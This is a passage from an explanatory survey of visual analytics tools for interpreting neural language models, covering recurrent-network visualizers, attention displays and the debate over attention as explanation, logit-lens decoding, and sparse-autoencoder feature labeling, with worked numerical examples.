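An average response hides the effect of context, so RNNVis has a second view that follows one sentence word by word. The GRU responded more strongly to "though" in "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" than when the two halves were swapped. In the original order, "though" signals a turn from praise to complaint.

Ming and colleagues asked four experts to compare the original GRU with the retrained one and guess which was better. All four guessed correctly, which would happen by chance one time in 16. This is weak evidence, but unlike LSTMVis's visitor numbers, it comes from a test of whether people can use the display to judge a model.

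### Finding the faulty stage of a translation

LSTMVis and RNNVis show what a trained network has stored, while RNNbow, another tool from 2017, shows how gradients flow back through the steps during training. Translation systems are harder to analyze because a mistake can come from any of several parts. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) divides the process into five stages. An encoder turns the source words into vectors, and a decoder does the same for the translation so far. Attention weights link the two, a prediction layer gives each possible next word a probability, and a search assembles the final sentence.

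Their main example is a German sentence that ends "wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird", or "when it gets dark in the streets". The system translated this as "when it gets to the streets" and left out "dark". The analyst examines one stage at a time:

- For the encoder, the software finds the 20 most similar vectors from a large sample of training sentences. Most come from other uses of *dunkel* and its variants, so the encoder seems to have represented the word properly.
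- The decoder's vectors after "gets" resemble vectors from training sentences where the next word was "dark", "darker" or "darkness".
- The attention weight on *dunkel* is high at the right moment.
- The prediction layer gives "to" a slightly higher probability than "dark".
- The search never follows up "dark" at all.

Beam search extends several partial translations at once but keeps only the *K* most probable at each step. With *K* = 1 and made-up numbers, suppose "to" has probability 0.41 and its best continuation 0.3, while "dark" has probability 0.40 and its best continuation 0.6. The sentence with "dark" is almost twice as probable overall, at 0.24 against 0.12, but the search has already discarded "dark" in favor of "to".

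To test this, the analyst clicks on "dark" to force the word into the translation, and the system completes the sentence correctly. Strobelt and colleagues conclude that the search was probably too narrow. The edit shows that the other stages can produce the right sentence once "dark" is in place, but not that a wider search would have chosen that sentence. The researchers could have checked this by running the system again with a larger *K*.

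Seq2Seq-Vis also lets analysts replace a source word with a similar one or overwrite the attention weights. Editing one stage and running the rest is an intervention in Joshi and colleagues' sense, although each edit tests only one sentence. LSTMVis and RNNVis, by contrast, work from recorded states and so can only reveal associations.

The vectors themselves can also be informative. In a small system that converts dates letter by letter, Strobelt and colleagues looked at the encoder's vector after the letters "Ma". Its nearest neighbours came about equally from "March" and "May", so the vector seems to represent both possibilities until the next letter arrives. In an undertrained translator that produced "in Stuttgart in Stuttgart", a projection of the decoder's vectors showed their path returning to nearly the same place.

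### Changing the model to make it readable

All these systems explain a network that somebody has already trained. Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *RetainVis*, instead changed the network so that its output is a sum of readable parts. Their model predicts a patient's risk of heart failure or cataract from a series of medical visits, each with a list of codes for diagnoses, treatments and prescriptions. Two recurrent networks read the visits. One computes a weight *α*ₜ for each visit, and the other a vector of weights **β**ₜ. The contribution of code *k* at visit *t* is

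*s*ₜ,*k* = *α*ₜ **w** · (**β**ₜ ⊙ **e**ₖ),

where **e**ₖ is the learned vector for the code and **w** holds the output weights. The contributions add up exactly to a total score *s*, and the predicted risk is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For example, contributions of 1.2, 0.5 and −0.7 give a score of 1.0 and a risk of 73%.

The contribution scores here are the model's actual calculation, so the analyst doesn't have to worry about whether they match it, as they would with a post-hoc method. But a code's contribution is still not the effect of removing it. If nothing else changed, removing the first code would leave the other two adding up to −0.2, a risk of 45%. However, both recurrent networks also take that code as input, so removing it can change the weights on everything else. These networks, which set the weights, are also as hard to interpret as before.

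Making a model more readable need not make it less accurate. On records from 63,030 Korean patients, the new model predicted heart failure with an area under the curve (the chance of ranking a random future case above a random non-case) of 0.954, compared with 0.906 for an ordinary GRU. Some of this gain came from information about the time between visits, but the figure was still 0.946 without it. The new model also read the visits in both directions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of making the contributions additive.

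The interface, RetainVis, lets users add or remove codes, move visits in time and ask for some codes to count more, then retrains part of the model within a second. In one scenario, the model gave a patient who developed heart failure a risk of only 7.6%. The analyst suspected that records of unrelated injuries had interfered. She removed them, moved some visits closer together and asked for more weight on hypertension and three other codes. The risk rose to 60%. Since she changed three things at once, one of them a direct request for higher scores, the result is weak evidence that the injury records had interfered.

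Medical experts who advised the team were not sure that clinicians would want so much detail. One pointed out that every contribution score is another thing for a doctor to check. They preferred a simpler tool that picks out a few points for discussion and gives its reasons only when asked.

Another way to alter the model is to pair an LSTM with a hidden Markov model, which moves between a small number of discrete states. *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models* (2016) reports that the combination predicted text slightly better than a lone LSTM of the same size, and that the two parts learned partly different features of the text, such as spaces and punctuation.

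### When one dimension mixes several meanings

Displays of single cells are only useful if single cells mean something, and a network can store facts perfectly well without that. Suppose a network has to remember whether it is inside a quotation (*a* = 1 if so, −1 if not) and whether the subject of the sentence is plural (*b* = 1 or −1). It could store

*h*₁ = (*a* + *b*)/2 and *h*₂ = (*a* − *b*)/2.

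A later layer can recover both facts exactly, since *a* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *b* = *h*₁ − *h*₂. But neither dimension alone detects quotations, because the state is (1, 0) in a quotation with a plural subject and (0, 1) in one with a singular subject. An analyst who selected the quotation with the plural subject in LSTMVis would get dimension 1, and the search would miss every quotation with a singular subject.

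Real networks seem to do a lot of this. Ming and colleagues found that each word generally changes almost every hidden unit, and that one unit may respond strongly to many words. That fits Karpathy's estimate of 5%.

There is also a case for reading single cells. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2017), a survey of attempts to combine neural networks with logic, took Karpathy and colleagues' findings as a sign that LSTMs are closer to readable symbols than fully distributed networks. The architecture gives some reason to expect this. Each LSTM cell has its own forget gate, so one cell is well suited to storing a fact that the network must keep for a long time and then erase all at once. Whether the text is inside quotes or brackets is a fact of this kind, but the topic or tone of a passage is not.

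Looking at groups of dimensions helps somewhat. LSTMVis matches sets of dimensions, RNNVis clusters them, and the hidden Markov paper colours text by clusters of whole state vectors. According to *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (2018), such grouping often prevents analysts from auditing individual cells. Grouping also doesn't separate *a* from *b* in the example, because that requires adding and subtracting dimensions. Researchers now use sparse autoencoders on large language models to search for such combinations directly.

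### After transformers

Transformers have replaced recurrent networks as text predictors. Thomas (2025) recalls in *Revisiting Karpathy's 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'* how surprising it was that a network trained on raw characters could write passable imitation Shakespeare. A transformer's attention heads can draw on separate vectors for all the earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to compress everything it has read into one running vector.

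The line chart in LSTMVis fell out of use after this change. It was already hard to read above 500 dimensions, and the experts who advised on Seq2Seq-Vis rejected a similar chart as too noisy. Other ideas carried over easily because they don't depend on recurrence. Researchers still colour text by the activation of one unit or feature, search a corpus for passages that activate it, and draw attention weights as links between words. They also still change a value inside the network and run the rest of the computation to see the effect. Seq2Seq-Vis was compatible with transformer encoders from the start.

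Recurrent memory remains important in reinforcement learning. DRLViz displays an agent's memory as a heatmap. Strobelt and colleagues had tried heatmaps for LSTMVis and dropped them, partly because a heatmap draws attention to neighbouring rows even though the order of the dimensions has no meaning.

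## Following information through a transformer

In a transformer, information moves between tokens only through the attention heads. The first visual analytics tools for transformers drew the heads' attention weights to show which words influenced which. Experiments then showed that these weights can be misleading, and newer tools translate the model's internal vectors into words or estimate how much each component adds to them.

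### Attention and the residual stream

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query **q**, a key **k** and a value **v**. As Vig (2019) explains in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, the weight that position *i* gives to position *j* is

*α*ᵢⱼ = exp(**q**ᵢ · **k**ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(**q**ᵢ · **k**ₘ / √*d*),

where *d* is the number of dimensions in a query or key. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head's output at position *i* is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ *α*ᵢⱼ**v**ⱼ. In GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, the sums cover only position *i* and the positions before it. In BERT, a Google model that learned by filling in hidden words, they cover the whole input.

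Suppose the text is "the dog barked", *d* is 4, and the head is computing its output for "barked". The numbers are invented, and the value vectors have only two dimensions to keep the table short.

| Token | **q** · **k** | Divided by √*d* | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (10, 0) | (0.90, 0) |
| dog | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.67) |
| barked | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) | (0.24, 0.24) |

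The output is about (1.1, 0.9). A chart of the weights would show that "dog" has about seven times the weight of "the", but not that "the" contributes more to the output because its value vector is ten times as long.

After the heads, a feed-forward network processes each token separately. Both the heads and the feed-forward network add their results to the token's running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer *l* computes

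**h**⁽ˡ⁾ = **h**⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + **a**⁽ˡ⁾ + **f**⁽ˡ⁾,

where **a** comes from the attention heads and **f** from the feed-forward network. The final vector is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything that the layers added. It also means that, a few layers up, the vector at "dog" contains material from other words. A large weight on that position is a weight on the whole mixture.

### Three ways to display attention

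BERT's larger version has 24 layers of 16 heads, so one input produces 384 tables of weights. Vig's tool, BertViz, shows them at three scales. The model view has a thumbnail for every head, which helps the analyst find heads with a particular pattern. For a pair of sentences, for example, a cross-hatched thumbnail indicates a head that links words in one sentence to words in the other. The head view draws lines between tokens, with heavier lines for larger weights. The neuron view splits the product **q** · **k** by dimension to show how a weight arises.

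Some heads have simple patterns, such as always attending to the previous word or linking the items in a list. In one GPT-2 head, the attention weights decreased gradually with distance. The neuron view showed that the queries were almost the same for every word, so the pattern hardly depended on the text. It also showed that a few dimensions seemed to produce the pattern. Vig suggested that editing those dimensions could change how far back the head attends, but didn't try it.

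Vig also gave GPT-2 the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by "She" or "He". The model continued as if "She" meant the nurse and "He" meant the doctor. From "She", one attention head put a large weight on "nurse", while from "He" it put more weight on "doctor". This head may therefore contribute to gender bias in the model. Confirming that would require turning the head off and checking whether the continuations change.

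BertViz shows where a head attends but not what information is there. Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) addressed this in *exBERT* by adapting the corpus search that two of them had built for LSTMVis. The analyst picks a token, and the tool lists the 50 tokens with the most similar vectors in a reference text, along with their parts of speech and grammatical roles. It can also compare tokens by the output of chosen heads.

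In their example, Hoover and colleagues hid the word "escape" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city", and used *The Wizard of Oz* as the reference text. In an early layer, the hidden word's vector mostly matched the most common tokens, such as punctuation and "the". Some matches were verbs at layer 5, and by layer 6 they were clearly verbs. At the last layer, the model's suggestions included "hear" and "breathe". The head search found signs of a verb at layer 5, before the token's own vector showed them clearly. No single head in that layer picked out the verb's direct object, "din", but two heads together did so fairly well.

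*Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) traces which words could have contributed information to a classifier's decision. BERT classifies text using the final vector of a special marker at the start of the input. The tool works backwards from that marker, finding every token in the layer below to which at least one head gives a weight above a threshold, then repeats the search for each of those tokens. It draws the layers as rings, with the marker at the centre.

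The tool also gives each word an influence score, based on how many heads carry information from the word towards the marker. Each layer counts half as much as the one after it, and the score is an average over layers. If a word has two such heads in the last layer and four in the layer before it, its score is (2 + 0.5 × 4) / 2 = 2.

Its main use is to compare BERT before and after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). One task was to decide whether a sentence answers a question such as "What percentage of this farmland grows wheat?" In the fine-tuned model, the answer "more than 50%" drew on "what" in the previous layer and on the rest of the question one layer earlier. When two sentences were not paraphrases, the fine-tuned model attended to the phrases that differed, while the original model did not.

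DeRose and colleagues collected feedback from three language researchers and seven online participants. All seven online participants thought the fine-tuned model attended better to relevant details, but they probably knew which model was which. Each display also covers only one example. In the tool, several attention paths between two words count as strong evidence of influence, although it leaves out value vectors and feed-forward networks.

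A later tool, *AttentionViz* (2023), puts queries and keys into a shared space so that an analyst can compare all the attention heads at once, in both image and language models. Like the earlier displays, it helps people find patterns in the attention weights but does not show whether those patterns explain the output.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the words with large weights are responsible for a prediction. They mostly used LSTMs that read a text in both directions and then took a single attention-weighted average of the hidden states:

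*ŷ* = *σ*(**θ** · Σₜ *α*ₜ**h**ₜ),

where **θ** holds the output weights and *σ* turns the score into a probability.

Jain and Wallace first compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings based on gradients and on how much the output changes when a word is left out. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship. For film reviews, the average correlation between the attention and gradient rankings was 0.37. For a simpler model, in which each vector depends only on its own word, it was about 0.65. They acknowledged that many irrelevant words could lower such correlations. However, the gradient and leave-one-out rankings generally agreed much better with each other than either did with attention.

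The second experiment kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and an alternative set highlighted "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with both. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the prediction by only 0.006. For many texts in every dataset, a search found very different weights that barely changed the prediction.

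This can happen when positions have similar scores. Let *s*ₜ = **θ** · **h**ₜ be the score of position *t*, and suppose that three positions score −5, −5 and 1. Weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give a total of −4.7, as do weights of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, so both produce a probability of 0.009. In an LSTM, "was" can have nearly the same score as "waste" because its hidden state also contains information about the surrounding words.

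However, when the model identified a patient as diabetic from hospital notes, changing the attention weights often changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace suggest this is because a few words in the notes clearly indicate diabetes, so the prediction falls if those words get too little weight.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made two objections. First, a trained model computes its attention weights together with everything else, so replacing them by hand for one text at a time doesn't show that any actual model would produce the replacements. Second, a yes-or-no classifier reduces a review of about 179 tokens to one number, so many sets of weights can be expected to give the same answer, and the existence of a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

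Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the models needed attention at all by giving every word equal weight. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy that accounts for both misses and false alarms) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes. They concluded that datasets like the news articles, where attention makes little difference, can't be used to test whether attention explains a model's predictions.

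Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model to match the first model's predictions while using different attention weights. This was a fairer version of Jain and Wallace's search, because one set of parameters had to work for every text. The training often succeeded. For film reviews, one such model's attention weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.615 on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. Its predictions differed by only 0.022 on average, and its F1 score was still 0.905. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that this should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the one true explanation.

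Their best evidence for attention came from a small network that processes each word without context. They imposed various word weights on it and measured its F1 score.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
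| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights were useful to a different network, so they aren't arbitrary. On three of the four datasets, the alternative weights were much worse. This shows that ordinary attention tends to pick out informative words, but the LSTM's own prediction may not depend on those weights, because the alternative LSTM could get information about "waste" from the hidden state at "was". The small network can't do this.

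Much of the disagreement is about what an explanation should do. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. Attention may provide a plausible explanation that isn't faithful.

The later paper *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that making the second model copy even the first model's mistakes pushes it towards similar attention, so the test may understate how much the weights can vary. But *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The weights may therefore be able to vary most in simple classification.

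Neither side's experiments used transformers, but the mixing that Jain and Wallace blamed also occurs in transformers and increases with every layer. A line in BertViz therefore only suggests where information flows, and an intervention is needed to support that interpretation.

### Decoding vectors into words

At the top of a language model, an output matrix **W** turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In 2020, a blogger called nostalgebraist proposed applying the same step to the vectors of earlier layers, a method known as the logit lens. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, write it as

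*p* = softmax(**h** / √((1/*d*) Σᵢ *h*ᵢ²) · **W**),

where *d* is now the length of **h**, and softmax exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum. The division by the square root copies a rescaling step in models such as Llama and Mistral.

The method relies on the residual stream, since later layers add to the same vector that the output matrix is eventually applied to. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "Rome", with direction (1, 0), and "Paris", with direction (0, 1). If the vector after some layer is (1, 2), the logit lens gives "Paris" a probability of 65%. If the next layer adds (3, 0), the vector becomes (4, 2), and "Rome" has 65% instead. The analyst can see at which layer the leading answer changed.

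The logit lens works less well in earlier layers, which may encode information in directions that the output matrix doesn't use, and its reliability varies between models. It can only return single tokens, which are often fragments of words. It also tends to show what the model would output next, which may differ from what the vector represents. And since the probabilities add up to 1, some token always ranks first, even if no word could express the vector's meaning.

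The Tuned Lens (2023) tries to fix the problem with early layers by training a small correction for each one, **ĥ** = **h** + **Ah** + **b**, so that the decoded probabilities match the model's final output. However, the correction may learn a correlation that the model's later layers don't use.

InTraVisTo, by Brunello and colleagues, uses a simpler method that needs no training. Many models have one matrix for turning tokens into vectors and another for turning vectors back into tokens. InTraVisTo decodes each layer's vectors with a blend of the two, using mostly the input matrix in early layers and mostly the output matrix in late ones. It displays the results in a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Each cell shows the most likely word, with darker colours for higher probabilities. The user can also decode only what the attention heads or the feed-forward network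 added.

### Tracing contributions and changing them

A second view in InTraVisTo estimates where the information in a vector came from. It gives an update **δ** to the vector **x** the share

‖**δ**‖ / (‖**δ**‖ + ‖**x**‖),

and works backwards from the output, dividing each share among the components below. The result is a Sankey diagram, in which wider bands mean larger contributions. The calculation is cheap, but it uses only the lengths of the vectors. If **x** is (10, 0), the updates (3, 0) and (−3, 0) both get a share of 23%, although one strengthens what is already there and the other weakens it.

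The LM Transparency Tool, which Tufanov and colleagues released in 2024, also traces contributions. According to Brunello and colleagues, it shows the attention paths that contribute most to a chosen vector, whereas BertViz and similar tools show each head's pattern without comparing how much the components contribute. Swapping activations between runs, as Żukowska and colleagues did for image classifiers, is more rigorous, but Brunello and colleagues avoided it because of the computation it requires.

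Their main example is an error by Mistral 7B, a small open language model. Asked to reverse 13843234, it answered 43234381 instead of 43234831. The grid showed that the model settled on the first wrong digit, "3", about one layer later than on the correct digits, and with a lower probability. Four layers from the top, the feed-forward network's update decoded to the correct digit, "8", but the residual stream still decoded to "3". In the Sankey diagram, that update made up 1.7% of the flow, while the other contributions at that layer each made up at least 1.8%. Brunello and colleagues guessed that the model had computed the right digit but that the update was too weak to replace the wrong one.

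InTraVisTo lets the user test such a guess by editing the vector. If **e**₁ is the direction of the old token and **e**₂ that of the new one, both of length 1, the edited vector is

**h** + (**h** · **e**₁)(**e**₂ − **e**₁).

This removes the part of **h** that points towards "3" and adds an equally large part that points towards "8". The model then produced 432348313, which is the correct eight digits followed by an extra 3.

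The edit changed the output as intended, but it is weak evidence for the diagnosis. Writing "8" into the vector would probably make the model output an 8 regardless of what caused the error. A better test would be to strengthen the feed-forward update that contained the "8" and see whether that corrects the output. The difference between 1.7% and 1.8% is also too small to mean much in a single example.

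InTraVisTo runs a model live and lets users intervene. *AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026), a simpler tool for teaching, plays recorded runs of several open models as step-by-step animations in a web browser.

### LatentLens and image tokens

Many vision-language models consist of an image network attached to a language model. The image network produces a vector for each patch of the picture, and a small connector converts these vectors into a form the language model can process alongside words. The resulting image tokens do not correspond to any entry in the vocabulary, so they are hard to interpret with the logit lens.

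In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compare image tokens with words in context instead. They ran about three million short image descriptions, such as "multiple cows standing in a field", through the language model and stored vectors from eight of its layers, with up to 20 examples of each token per layer. For any image token, LatentLens finds the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity and shows the words and phrases they came from. A patch of a clock tower, for example, may match the word "clocks" in "large tower with clocks". This resembles exBERT's search, except that the query comes from an image.

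To score the method, Krojer and colleagues showed GPT-5 the image, the patch and the top five words. They counted an image token as interpretable if at least one word fitted. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers they tested, LatentLens made 68% of image tokens interpretable, against 24% for the logit lens and 32% for a method that compares image tokens with the model's input vocabulary. They also tried the Tuned Lens on four of the models. It did slightly better than the logit lens on one and worse on the other three.

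One reason for the gap is that the logit lens can return plausible continuations of a word instead of the word itself. At one patch in an image of written text, LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "es" and "potato". Another reason is that image tokens entering the language model already resemble text vectors from its middle layers more than those from its first layer. Krojer and colleagues call this the "Mid-Layer Leap".

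The 68% depends on a generous standard, under which a word could count if it named something elsewhere in the picture or had only an abstract connection to the patch. GPT-5's judgments matched human ones in 84.4% of 1,020 cases. As a baseline, image tokens from a connector that had barely begun training still scored about 12%. The lead over the other methods is too large for these problems to explain, since GPT-5 judged every method.

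LatentLens did much worse on some widely used models, averaging 33% to 35% on two of the larger ones. In an update from November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced the drops to "hub neighbours", a few stored vectors that were the nearest match for most image tokens whatever the picture showed.

Hubs can arise when vectors share a large common component. Suppose the image tokens for a cat and a dog are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the stored vectors are (1, 1) for "cat", (1, −1) for "dog" and (10, 0) for an unrelated word. Both image tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the unrelated word and only 0.77 with the correct one. Subtracting the average image token leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and subtracting the average stored vector leaves (−3, 1), (−3, −1) and (6, 0), so each image token is now closest to the correct word.

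Krojer and colleagues make a similar correction. They subtract each dimension's mean and divide by its standard deviation, computing both from other inputs and treating image and text vectors separately. On the three models with the largest drops, this raised the share of interpretable tokens to roughly 50% to 80% at every layer. The low scores had therefore come largely from how LatentLens compared vectors. An analyst can look for the same problem in any nearest-neighbour display, including exBERT, by checking whether unrelated inputs keep returning the same matches.

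A readable image token may still have no effect on the model's answer. Krojer and colleagues suggest ablating readable and unreadable image tokens and comparing the effects on performance, but they have not yet studied how the words LatentLens finds relate to what the model does.

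## Sparse features and written labels in large language models

A language model's vector at a single token usually encodes several pieces of information. The most widely used method for separating them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns features that a second language model then labels. The labels let an analyst search the model's internal representation by typing a word, but many labels are wrong, and many features have no clear meaning.

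### Why single neurons mix meanings

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, called superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

Suppose a model has only two neurons to represent cats, taxes and rain. It could give these concepts the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are as far apart as possible. All three concepts then change the first neuron's activation, and taxes and rain also change the second's. No rotation could give each concept its own neuron, because there are more concepts than neurons.

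The model can still tell the concepts apart if they rarely occur together. A text that contains only the cats concept, at strength 2, produces the vector (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and setting the negative values to zero leaves only cats. But if cats and taxes occur together, each with strength 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both concepts appear at half their true strength.

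Cammarata disputes this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that the muddled neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 came from problems with its architecture, made worse by weak interpretability tools. He finds 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the network's size or training data. This is hard to reconcile with Zimmermann and colleagues' experiments, in which people predicted the responses of units in newer image networks no better than those of InceptionV1. Better tools might account for some of the difference, but Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis.

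In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons in language models are sparse and predictable and have concise descriptions. They sort each neuron's uses into "modes". One neuron's uses mostly relate to Colorado, but it has a rare mode for tornadoes. If this holds up, analysts may be able to skip the step of learning new features. Most existing tools, however, use SAE features.

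### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that an analyst trains on a language model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. Its encoder turns an activation vector **x** into a much longer list of feature activations **f**, and its decoder tries to rebuild **x** from the list:

**f** = ReLU(**Ex** + **b**),

**x̂** = **Df** + **c**.

Each column of **D** is the direction of one feature, so the decoder describes **x** as a weighted sum of directions. A common training loss is

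*L* = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ.

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes feature activations, which pushes most features to zero. Some SAEs instead limit the number of active features directly.

Besides removing features that don't belong in the reconstruction, the penalty weakens those that do. Suppose one feature with a direction of length 1 should have the value 2. The SAE minimizes (2 − *f*)² + *λf*, and the best value is *f* = 2 − *λ*/2. With *λ* = 0.4, the feature gets 1.8 instead of 2.

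A common SAE for Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google, turns 3,584 numbers into 16,384 features, of which typically less than 1% are active on any given input. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. Researchers hope these features will match human concepts, but the loss doesn't require them to.

### Writing and scoring a label

To find out what a feature responds to, researchers collect passages of text that activate it. If it activates on the words "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", it probably relates to mathematics. For thousands of features, researchers give the passages to a language model, called the explainer, and ask it to describe what the activating words have in common.

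The choice of passages affects what the explainer can learn about a feature. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) used the 16 passages with the strongest activation. In DECODE, Kim and colleagues divided each feature's passages into four bands by activation strength and took five from each, so their explainer also saw what activates the feature weakly.

A feature's strongest activations can suggest a meaning it doesn't have. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) examined the sentences that most activated a neuron or a direction in BERT. The top sentences from one collection often seemed to share a simple theme, but those from another seemed to share a different one. Any one collection covers only a narrow range of the language. The same problem could affect SAE labels, and sampling weaker activations doesn't solve it if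 all the passages come from the same source.

To check a label, researchers test whether it helps to predict where the feature is active. Kim and colleagues compute three scores, each with 0.5 as the chance level:

- For the detection score, a second language model, the scorer, reads the label and a mixture of passages and picks those that should activate the feature.
- For the fuzz score, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature.
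- For the embedding score, software turns the label and the passages into vectors and computes how often an activating passage is closer to the label than a non-activating one.

For example, if two activating passages have similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 with the label, and two non-activating passages have 0.5 and 0.2, the activating passage is closer to the label in three of the four pairs, so the embedding score is 0.75. A high detection score with a low fuzz score suggests that the label describes the general context but misses the particular words.

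These tests are fairly easy because the non-activating passages are random. Suppose a feature responds to every word beginning with "sta" except "state". The label "words beginning with 'sta'" would still score well, since most random passages don't contain "state". Using one model to both write and score labels, as DECODE did with Llama 3.1 70B, could also introduce some bias. Kim and colleagues expect this risk to be small because the scorer sorts examples instead of grading the quality of the writing.

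### Finding a feature among thousands

The public website Neuronpedia has a page for each feature, with its label, scores and activating passages, and users can search the labels. For Google's Gemma 2 models, it draws on 36,864 text segments of 128 tokens each, about 4.7 million tokens in total. The pages are useful to someone who already has a feature in mind, but they offer little help in choosing among thousands of features.

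*ConceptViz* lets the user search for features by typing a concept, such as "plant", and GPT-4o suggests a more precise wording. The software compares the query with the labels of features from all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b. It ranks the layers three times, by how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 closest labels each layer contains, and averages the ranks. The user then picks a layer and explores its features on a UMAP plot, where features with similar labels lie close together.

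Another view shows whether a label fits its feature. It ranks passages by how strongly they activate the feature and by how closely they resemble the label, then plots one rank against the other. Passages far from the diagonal are worth reading because their two ranks differ. In the plant example, the user chose a layer 4 feature labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics". One passage activated the feature strongly but had little in common with the label because it used "plant" to mean a factory, so the feature seemed to respond mainly to the word itself.

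The user can then type new text to see which tokens activate the feature, or steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction **d** to the activations:

**h** ← **h** + *s***d**.

A story about a beautiful garden contained more plants when *s* was positive and moved on to the surroundings and emotions when *s* was negative. This shows that the direction can influence the output, but it doesn't show what the model does on its own. The same limit applies to the "8" that Brunello and colleagues wrote into a vector.

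Users can tell similar-looking features apart by typing new text. For example, one feature responded to superheroes in general, while a nearby feature on the map responded to entertainment franchises such as *Harry Potter* but not to the mythological heroes Hercules and Sun Wukong.

Twelve computer science students, all with some prior knowledge of SAEs, tried ConceptViz. They first looked for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and then explored a concept of their choice. Their average ratings for each part of the tool ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5. One participant said that steering sometimes took several attempts to produce anything meaningful. The study didn't compare ConceptViz with another tool or report how often people found the right feature.

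*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAE Semantic Explorer, a tool that lets users load a list of concepts instead of typing one query. One of the paper's lists has 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals. Of the roughly 65,000 features in each layer of Gemma-2-2b, the tool selects those whose labels resemble a concept on the list.

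The tool also draws a ball mapper graph, because UMAP can separate features that are neighbours in the original space. It covers the features' vectors with overlapping balls of a chosen radius, draws a node for each ball and links two nodes if their balls share a feature. Two features about music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space but not on the UMAP plot, and the graph put them in the same node. Another node, on the border between food and animals, contained features about sugar, honey and bees.

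The graph also depends on its settings, including which points are chosen as ball centres. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and a radius of 1, a single ball centred on 1 covers everything and gives one node, while balls centred on 0 and 2 give two linked nodes. Counting clusters in such a graph is therefore no more reliable than counting them on a UMAP plot, but features that share a node are close in the original space.

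Concept Explorer, Marcílio-Jr and Eler's tool, is for users who don't have a concept in mind. It arranges the labels of 36,864 features from SmolLM2, a small open model, on maps at several levels of detail. The top level shows a few landmark features. To choose them, the software simulates random walks between similar labels and keeps the features whose labels the walks visit most often. Selecting a landmark opens a map of the features around it. Marcílio-Jr and Eler used these maps to find a rare feature for dashes and list markers inside a large group about punctuation.

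The map shows which labels have similar wording, so a systematic mistake by GPT-5 mini, which wrote the labels, can look like a discovery. One group contains placeholder markers such as double angle brackets, and some labels describe words highlighted with these brackets. But the prompt given to GPT-5 mini used double angle brackets to mark the active token in every passage, and the model seems to have treated some of these marks as part of the text. An analyst could catch the error by checking the original passages, which the tool displays beside the map.

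### Tracing a single answer through features

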